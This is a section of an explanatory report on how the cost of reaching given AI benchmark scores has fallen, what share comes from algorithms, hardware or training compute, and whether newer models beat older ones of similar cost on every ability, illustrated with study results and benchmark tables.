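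Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article on the report, lists the five benchmarks as a mock version of AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPQA-Diamond, a set of chess puzzles and a set of puzzles from an unnamed game. The last column of the table shows the fall if each quarterly rate lasted a year.

| What got cheaper | Fall per quarter | Factor per year |
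|---|---|---|
| Games | 39–43% | 7–9 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Average of all five, when a score is first reached | 66% | 75 |
| Average of all five, two years later | 32% | 5 |

The cost of reaching a given score falls only a little faster each quarter in mathematics than in games, but the difference compounds quickly. After two years, the cost is 50 to 90 times lower in games and 260 to 350 times lower in mathematics. Reasoning training may be part of the reason, since developers have applied it heavily to mathematics. All five benchmarks have short, definite answers, so they don't show whether good writing, factual accuracy or long office tasks got cheaper at similar rates.

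Pplware also reports the study's own cautions that it has only three years of data, that the rates can reasonably be averaged in several ways, and that real users save less because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

### Why newly reached scores get cheap fastest

The slowdown from 66% to 32% a quarter suggests that the frontier moves fastest just below the highest scores. The pattern holds in three of the five benchmarks. However, the scores with two years of price history are the ones that models from 2023 and 2024 could reach, so the effect of a score's age is hard to separate from the effect of its difficulty.

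Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Price of Progress* when they grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The analysis used the price per token, so it did not account for the longer answers of reasoning models. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

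A temporary premium could explain part of the pattern. The first company to offer a new capability may be able to charge more until competitors catch up, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* explains. Emberson and Roodman suggest this but did not test it. The premium is probably not the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster at higher scores among open-weight models, where markups are smaller.

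The shape of the cost curves can produce the same pattern without any premium. In the earlier invented comparison of three reasoning models, model S scores 8 points more than the old model at every level of spending. If we interpolate between the listed budgets, the price falls about 6-fold for a score of 50, 20-fold for 55, and about 160-fold for 56. The old model's curve had almost flattened, so gaining the last point was extremely expensive, and any model with a higher curve could reach the same score for much less. Prices can therefore fall very fast near the top even when scores improve equally at every budget.

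Comparing scores at a fixed budget avoids this problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA-Diamond had levelled off among models below a given cost, and that cheaper models improved more slowly. In mathematics and programming, scores rose at similar rates whatever the budget. On the mock AIME, for example, a 10-cent run matched what a $1 run had achieved three months earlier. In their fitted models, holding cost constant almost halves the yearly improvement on GPQA-Diamond but reduces it by only about 15% on the mock AIME. So the frontier seems to have moved at all the budgets studied for mathematics, but more at the expensive end for science questions. This may be because GPQA-Diamond depends more on stored knowledge, and small models can store less.

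In November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low- and middle-cost part of the GPQA-Diamond frontier, while closed models made up most of the top. Among the open models, dense ones were the most cost-efficient at the lowest accuracy, and mixture-of-experts models increasingly led at higher accuracy. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer and had other improvements, so their architecture may not be the cause of their lead.

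Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This is consistent with falling prices for any fixed score, because different models hold the record over time. A record score has no earlier price, so its price series begins only when someone first pays to reach it.

### How much of the price fall comes from algorithms?

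Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year. This estimate depends on their corrections for profit margins and hardware, both of which use only models that were on the frontier at their release. The last two rows of the table replace their hardware figure with alternatives.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
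| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Divided by 1.43, as published | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Divided by 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Divided by 1.49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The published divisor seems to come from a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the same hardware performance costs 30% less each year, which gives 1/0.7 = 1.43. But according to the title of the analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which gives 1.30. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% gives 1.49. The result stays close to 3 with any of these divisors.

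The measure of hardware performance matters more. All three divisors reflect the number of operations a chip can perform, but generating text also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes an index that includes these, and reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If the same extra gain of about 1.8-fold had occurred in 2024 and 2025, only a factor of about 1.8 would remain for algorithms. The index covers a later period and one kind of use, so this remaining factor is closer to a lower bound than a corrected estimate.

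Hardware also improved unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the performance bought per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted new spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so a long-run average may understate the improvement in chips bought during that period. But sellers still run older chips alongside new ones.

Limiting the data to open-weight models, to correct for margins, reduces the estimated fall in price by a factor of 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on the mock AIME. If open-weight and closed models differed only in their margins, the factor should be about the same on both tests. Closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics, in which case the correction removes some real progress.

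Luna illustrates how much a price can change without a new model. According to Willison, OpenAI cut the input price fivefold, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. The announcement attributed a 20% reduction in serving costs to more efficient code, partly written by GPT-5.6 Sol. That saving accounts for a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of 4 to explain. OpenAI says the new prices reflect years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models, so it may have been passing on earlier savings, accepting a smaller margin, or both. The more efficient code presumably lowered costs without reducing the number of operations. Such savings would be part of the factor of 3, even though they wouldn't appear on a chart that measures cost in operations.

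Statistical uncertainty is larger than most of these adjustments. After the published hardware correction, the 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mock AIME. Programming had too little open-weight data to attempt the correction, and the interval for its total price fall includes no fall. Including open-weight models that were never on the frontier lowers the GPQA-Diamond figure to 0.85, meaning that prices fell more slowly than hardware costs. Restricting the sample to frontier models makes sense for studying the frontier, but it also selects the releases that improved on earlier ones.

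### A price index that falls much more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The 95% interval runs from 10% to 59%. Zhu placed models on a single capability scale, fitted to scores from 64 benchmarks, and used a statistical regression to relate their prices to capability and month:

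log p = α + β·θ + δ_t

Here p is a model's posted price, θ is its capability, and β measures how much more a buyer pays for extra capability. The term δ_t is the general price level in month t with capability held constant. Average posted prices rose slightly, but the models on sale became much more capable, so the price at constant capability fell.

Zhu's index differs from Epoch AI's 13-fold fall partly because it covers all the models for sale, including ones that a well-informed buyer would avoid. But Zhu also tracked the lowest prices. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold, with a range of 1.2 to 4.3 because of errors in measuring capability. Prices again seem to have fallen faster at higher capability levels, but even there they fell far more slowly than Epoch AI found.

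Zhu's use of price per token probably explains much of the remaining gap. If a new model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, it looks ten times cheaper in Epoch AI's index but no cheaper in Zhu's. Emberson and Roodman also started in 2023 and included scores on very hard tests, while Zhu's thresholds were capabilities many models had already reached by the start of 2025.

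Price per completed task would be a more direct comparison, but Zhu's data are too limited to estimate it reliably. The estimated price rose by more than 100% a year over a seven-month window but fell by 38% a year over a thirteen-month window. Both uncertainty intervals include zero change, and the two series start six months apart. The first version of Zhu's paper included a per-task result that Zhu has since withdrawn for lack of evidence. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold fall.

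Half of the per-token price decline came in two months, February and September 2025. The main new entries were DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Prices of models already on sale barely changed in those months. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, though its interval allows for a moderate fall or rise. A smooth yearly rate can therefore hide jumps that depend on when a few companies release cheap models.

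### Training compute at the top and below it

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the same unevenness in training compute. They studied 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With a regression, they divided each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

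Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last release periods. Efficiency also differed between developers by up to 61-fold. Even among models from one developer, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The next table applies this breakdown to the best model in each of the first and last periods, and to the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15% after a correction for guessing. Contributions are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Ten times as much compute adds about 0.79.

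| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| First and last model | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier of capability, the 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for more than all of the improvement. Below the frontier, better methods cut the compute needed to score about 15% by a factor of 50, or nearly 8,000 if smaller developers are included. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technical progress matters most below the frontier.

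That conclusion needs some qualification. The fit uses one value of shared progress for all model sizes, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the developers and the individual models. Choosing the smallest model that reaches a score favours unusually efficient models, whereas a model can hold the record just by being large. No earlier model had reached GPT-4.5's score with any amount of compute, so nobody could directly observe a compute saving at that level.

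When Mertens and colleagues analysed the larger and smaller models of major developers separately, they found the opposite pattern for shared progress. Their coefficients imply a gain of about 50-fold for the larger half and only 1.7-fold for the smaller half. Each estimate uses just 61 models, and the uncertainty is large enough that the two gains could be equal. Still, this comparison does not support the idea that shared methods help small models more.

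The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and Minitron 4B are also doubtful. GPT-4.5's is an outside estimate, and if it is too high, the analysis overstates compute's contribution, although the main pattern held when models with such estimates were excluded. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model, then training the smaller model to imitate it (distillation). The listed compute appears to cover only that final stage, so distillation probably accounts for much of the 50-fold saving.

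On a competition mathematics test, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the efficiency gap between models from the same developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some developers may have concentrated on mathematics, which would make their models look more efficient on that test than they are on other tasks.

### When developers train for the tests

Training on benchmark questions, or on very similar material, can make all these gains look larger than they are. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a rise from 15% to 20% caused by such training looks like a 2.8-fold gain in compute efficiency, and a rise from 70% to 75% looks like a 2.1-fold gain. In studies of the lowest price, a single cheap model with an inflated score can set a new minimum, which stands until a cheaper model reaches the same score.

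The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models. Zhu checked the nine that could be tested for score changes between release years that general capability did not explain, and found them in six. Contamination is one possible cause, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price. The estimate dropped from 53% to 30% with a standard correction for errors in the capability estimates, and from 40% to 29% with Zhu's original method, though the second drop could be due to chance. Removing the benchmarks changed the distances between models on the capability scale, and the estimate depends on those distances as well as on the ranking.

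The bias is probably uneven, because developers have more reason to prepare for well-known tests than for obscure puzzles. This could explain part of the gap between mathematics and games in Epoch AI's data. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the cost of a given score fell about as fast on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished, as on the mock AIME.

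## How likely is it that one system beats another at everything?

The chance that a newer system beats an older one at every ability depends on how many abilities there are and how closely they rise and fall together. Falling prices and rising average scores don't show whether it does.

### From one ability to twenty

Take two systems of equal cost that get random scores on d independent abilities, with no ties. Each is equally likely to win on any one ability, so the chance that a given system wins on all of them is

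P = (1/2)^d = 2^(−d)

This probability is one in eight with three abilities and about one in a million with 20. The probability that either system beats the other at everything is twice as high, which is still negligible for 20 abilities.

The developers of a newer system were trying to improve on the old one, so it is not a random draw. If it improves each of d abilities with probability p, independently of the others, it improves all of them, and so dominates its predecessor, with probability p^d. For p = 0.95 and 20 abilities, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though the system has only one regression on average. For a 95% chance of improving all 20, p would have to be about 0.997.

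Real abilities are correlated, which makes dominance much more likely than if they were independent. The table shows the chance that the first of two randomly chosen systems dominates the second, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation across systems.

| Number of abilities | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
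| 2 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 18% |

The middle column, for a correlation of 0.5, equals 1/(d + 1). At that correlation, a system's lead on ability j behaves like e_j − e_0, where e_0 is the same for every ability and all d + 1 numbers come from the same bell curve. The system leads on every ability only if e_0 is the smallest of these numbers, which has probability 1/(d + 1).

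Correlation also helps the newer system that improves each ability with probability 0.95. If its 20 changes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all of them are improvements rises from 36% to about 66%. The average number of regressions is still one, but they cluster, so more systems have none and a few have many.

### Regressions that come from noise

These calculations assume that we know each system's true ability, but a benchmark only estimates it from a limited number of questions. With n questions and a true accuracy of a, the standard error of the measured score is

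SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives a standard error of 4.8 percentage points for COPA, a benchmark with 100 questions, and at most 2 points for the ten other benchmarks. If two systems' scores have independent and equally large errors, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as high, or about 6.8 points on COPA.

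Now suppose a newer system is truly better on each of 20 tests, by two standard errors of the difference. Any one test has a 2.3% chance of showing a regression anyway, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97725²⁰ ≈ 37%

On COPA, a lead of two standard errors is almost 14 points. Successive models often differ by much less, so false regressions are probably more common in practice. If two systems were identical, about half of the 20 tests would show a regression, and the largest regression would average about 1.9 standard errors.

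Giving both systems the same questions usually reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose the newer system scores 76% on 100 questions and the older one scores 70%. The newer system solves 12 questions that the older one misses, and misses 6 that the older one solves. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the 6-point lead has a standard error of 6.3 points. If we compare the answers question by question, the standard error falls to 4.2 points, because the questions on which the systems agree no longer add noise.

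### What a sound test of dominance requires

Finding no significant regression does not establish dominance, because a small, noisy benchmark can easily miss real losses. A single significant regression does not refute dominance either, because it can occur by chance. If a researcher compares two identical systems on 20 independent tests and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" regression. Lowering the risk on each test to 0.25% keeps the overall risk below 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect. Repeating the suspicious tests with new questions helps, because the worst of 20 results tends to look worse than it really is.

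To support a claim of dominance, the researcher should decide beforehand the largest loss that would not matter, for example 2 points. The data then have to rule out a larger loss on every test. Each test can use the ordinary 95% confidence level without a correction for the number of tests, since the system has to pass all of them. Passing shows only that the newer system is no more than 2 points worse on any test, so the researcher must also show a real gain on at least one.

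This criterion is hard to meet when tests have few questions. If the two systems are equally good, an 80% chance of passing all 20 tests requires a standard error of about 0.5 points for each difference. If the systems disagree on 18% of questions, as in the example above, that takes roughly 7,000 questions per test. MMLU has about 16,000, but COPA has only 100. Fewer questions would be needed if the newer system had a clear lead on every test.

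The tests must also be sensitive to the abilities they are meant to measure. In the study with the COPA figures, models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scored 50.8%, about what guessing would give, on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell as compute rose. Neither test separated better models from worse ones at this scale, so equal scores on them would not be evidence of equal ability.

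### A general factor in model scores

Researchers have used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for intelligence tests, to study how abilities vary together. It takes the scores of many models on many tests and estimates a few underlying quantities, called factors, that account for most of the differences. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible.

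In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together, the factors explained 82% of the variation, but they were correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.51. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as expected with only 29 models.

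Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac planned to separate abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a general component and smaller ones for reasoning and programming.

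Two papers repeat the result with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor in scores published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a smaller set of models released up to 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
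| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are not strictly comparable. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors to make them easier to interpret, which spreads the variation among the factors, and Krakauer's 90% comes from only five tests. Still, systems that do well on one benchmark clearly tend to do well on others. Epoch AI also finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the correlation is only slightly lower between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) than within a category (0.79).

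### What a single scale leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the idea of a general factor furthest by giving each model a single number for capability. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because all benchmarks share the same scale, researchers can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

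Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But the formula cannot predict a regression, because a model with a higher C_m than another has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Regressions can appear only in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

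Some residuals follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Such differences matter most between models with similar overall capability, and they can easily change which of two models from the same generation scores higher on a benchmark. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a model two years newer may have a large enough general lead to score higher on nearly every benchmark.

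Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in similar data. The first component explains about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or acts as an office worker, and negative weight to video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", while GPT-5 scores lowest. This component is only borderline significant. The analysis also uses each model's best score across all its reasoning settings, so it does not compare models at the same cost.

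The post offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one, which they do because customers want capable all-round models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but dominance is less assured in a contingent one, because an ability that a developer neglects may stagnate or get worse. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

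### Do the correlations only reflect size?

Most of these studies compare models of very different sizes. The 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues have between 0.41 and 530 billion parameters, and all three factors rise with size. A large model usually beats a tiny one at everything, so abilities could appear closely linked even if, among models of equal cost, being better at one meant being worse at another.

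A positive correlation between scores across models can hide a trade-off among models of the same size. In an invented example, a model's mathematics score is z + s and its writing score is z − s, where z depends on size and s on how far the developer favours mathematics. Among models of the same size, each extra point in mathematics means one point less in writing, so the correlation is −1. But if the variance of z is four times that of s, differences in size alone make the correlation across all models positive, at (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = +0.6.

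Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that release dates have a similar effect, because models from different years differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each test, all ten correlations between the five tests stayed positive, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the general factor therefore remains among models of the same date, though they may still differ widely in size.

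Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between models' abilities. The correlations left after removing that factor averaged −0.24. However, the factor is a nearly equal-weighted average of five tests, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores sum to almost zero. This produces an average correlation of about −1/4 whether or not any trade-off exists. A more interesting result is the correlation of −0.80 between GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and the much harder GPQA-Diamond. Even this may partly reflect how little room strong models have to improve on GSM8K.

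The best large test of the objection is *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), which covers 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve of score against parameter count, then correlated the residuals between tasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Differences in size therefore account for part of the correlation, but most of it remains.

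In the bell-curve model used earlier, a rank correlation of 0.48 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.5. If two models were picked at random, the first would then have a 5% chance of beating the second on all 19 tasks. Without the adjustment for size, the chance would be about 11%, and if abilities were independent, it would be 1 in 524,288. These figures are rough because the actual correlations vary a great deal from pair to pair.

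However, two models of the same size can differ greatly in training compute, and therefore in cost. A newer model trained on far more text will often beat an older one of equal size at most things, which keeps the correlations high. The 19 tasks also come from a single benchmark, so they probably have more in common than mathematics and fiction writing do.

Kearns also argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis gave one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. Including size and correcting for the flattening of scores near the top and bottom gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%. But the correction alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have disappeared mainly because of the correction.

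Ruan and colleagues provide a useful way to think about equal training compute. In their fitted model, a model's capability profile S depends on its training compute C and its family f, meaning a series of models built by the same method:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

S, θ_f and ν_f are lists of numbers, one for each component. At equal compute, the difference between families A and B is

S_A − S_B = (θ_A − θ_B) · log C + (ν_A − ν_B)

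The entries in this difference can have different signs. One family can lead on the general component and another on programming, and which family leads can change as compute grows. Having few components makes dominance more likely but does not guarantee it.

A few pairs of models in the data from Burnell and colleagues come closer to equal cost. The data list OpenAI's original GPT-3 models and the later InstructGPT versions with the same sizes and amounts of training text. The table shows how the three factor scores changed from the original to the later version in each pair, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation among the 29 models. The last row uses text-davinci-003.

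| Pair | Parameters | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | +0.20 | −3.49 | +0.03 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | +0.18 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
| Curie | 13 billion | +0.15 | −1.09 | −0.05 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | +0.52 | +0.34 | +3.60 |

Only the largest model improved on all three factors. The smaller ones gained a little comprehension but lost much of their ability to predict ordinary text, as might be expected after OpenAI trained them to follow instructions instead. The davinci comparison is less controlled, because text-davinci-003 came out two and a half years after GPT-3 and probably used a newer base model. In a controlled comparison, Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 had nearly equal training costs, and each beat the other on some measures after pretraining. So even when abilities correlate highly across hundreds of models, one system can still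 lose to another of nearly equal cost on particular abilities.

### Reporting partial dominance

When neither system dominates, a researcher can still say how close one comes to dominating the other. The next table gives invented scores for three systems of equal cost.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Compromise system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 | 66 |
| Programming | 70 | 74 | 71 |
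| Factual recall | 80 | 72 | 75 |

The newer system improves on the older one in two of three tasks, and its worst loss is 8 points. Both figures are useful, but neither is enough alone. The share of tasks improved doesn't reflect the size of each change, and it depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry and both improve, the share rises from two thirds to three quarters with no change in either system. The worst loss leaves out any gains on other tasks, and with many noisy tests it will look large even if nothing has got worse.

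A buyer can combine the changes by giving each task a weight. If the weights for mathematics, programming and recall are u, v and w, and they add up to 1, the newer system wins whenever

15u + 4v − 8w > 0

With equal weights, the newer system leads by 3.7 points. It wins whenever recall gets less than a third of the total weight, and the older system wins whenever recall gets more than about 65%. Between these limits, the winner depends on how the buyer divides the remaining weight between mathematics and programming. The newer system wins under about 77% of all possible combinations of weights, but it would never lose if it dominated the older system.

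The lead also has a margin of error. If the errors in the three differences are independent, each with a standard error of 4 points, the 95% interval for the equal-weighted lead runs from about −0.9 to 8.2 points. This interval includes zero, so the choice between the systems is uncertain even under equal weights.

Weighting scores also assumes that a point means the same on every test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. Stretching the scale of one test can change which system has the higher weighted average, but not whether one system dominates another, because dominance depends only on which system does better on each task.

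Averages can also hide a useful system. No other system in the table dominates the compromise system, but no choice of weights gives it the highest average. It is still the only option for a buyer who needs at least 65 points in mathematics and 75 in recall.

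## Are newer systems better than older ones at everything for the same cost?

Newer systems usually beat older ones of similar cost on most tests, but rarely on all of them. The evidence is imperfect because developers choose which test results to publish and two releases seldom cost exactly the same. Still, it shows where newer systems do worse and often suggests why.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

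GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which Epoch AI compares on MMLU, are the cleanest match in training compute. GPT-3 got about 44% of the questions right in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and OpenAI reports about 85% for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort. The newer model is a mixture of experts that uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about a fiftieth of GPT-3's operations per token, although its reasoning makes its answers longer.

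One benchmark can't show that gpt-oss-20b is better than GPT-3 at everything, and GPT-3 may still be better at recalling obscure facts. GPT-3 has eight times as many total parameters, and the experiments with phone books suggested that total parameters limit how much a model can memorize. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b answers only about 7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-3 is older than SimpleQA, so there is no score from its release to compare.

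### Four models from the summer of 2026

Current models have far more published scores. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its premium model, in June 2026, the cheaper Claude Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed within days. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table includes every ability test in the announcement that has scores for Fable 5 and at least one other Claude model.

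| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 48.7 | 55.5 | – | 59.3 |
| AutomationBench (business processes) | 17.4 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 41.4 |
| BenchCAD (3D parts from drawings) | 67.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 95.9 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 87.4 | 90.8 | – | 91.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
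| DeepSWE (programming) | 69.9 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| FrontierCode, extended set | 64.9 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| FrontierCode, main set | 53.5 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | 50.3 | – | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.4 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 87.8 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.8 | 63.6 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
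| HealthBench Professional | 60.9 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 63.4 |
| ExploitGym (cybersecurity) | 28.4 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 89.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

OpenAI took each model's best score at any reasoning effort and did not list costs. A rough substitute is the average cost per task that Artificial Analysis publishes for its own collection of tests, though only costs measured at the same time are comparable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5 at $2.03 and Fable 5 at $2.75. By September it measured $3.14 for Fable 5 and $3.69 for Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). After Artificial Analysis changed its tests, its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

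| Newer model | Compared with | Cost per task | Tests better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Fable 5 | 26% lower | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | 18% higher | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | 57% lower | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Fable 5.1 more than doubled Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench Science, but it scored lower on DeepSWE, both parts of FrontierCode, HealthBench and ARC-AGI-1. Each drop was 3 points or less, so some may be noise. But three of the five were in programming, and Fable 5.1 also costs slightly more, so it is clearly not better than Fable 5 at everything for the same cost.

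Opus 5 trails Fable 5 by more on some tests, including by almost 15 points on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That tier has only about 40 problems, so the gap is about six problems. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 led by 146 Elo points on a test of long office projects, at a 20% lower cost. A lead of that size means winning about 70% of pairwise comparisons.

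Astra comes closest to beating an expensive rival on every benchmark. It loses to Fable 5.1 only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, where it trails by nearly 8 points. OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions for FrontierCode, such as not to create unnecessary test files, and these might account for its leads of 0.9 and 2.4 points there.

A model and its direct successor make a better comparison when their prices match. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists Opus 5 at the same price as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better on all of the company's life-science evaluations, including by 10.2 points on organic chemistry. At maximum effort, Opus 5 cost more per task than Opus 4.8 ($2.03 against $1.80), but Artificial Analysis found that at lower effort Opus 5 could beat the older model for less money. This is good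 evidence of improvement at equal cost, although it comes from an average score and from Anthropic's tests in one field.

### Nearly the same score for a tenth of the price

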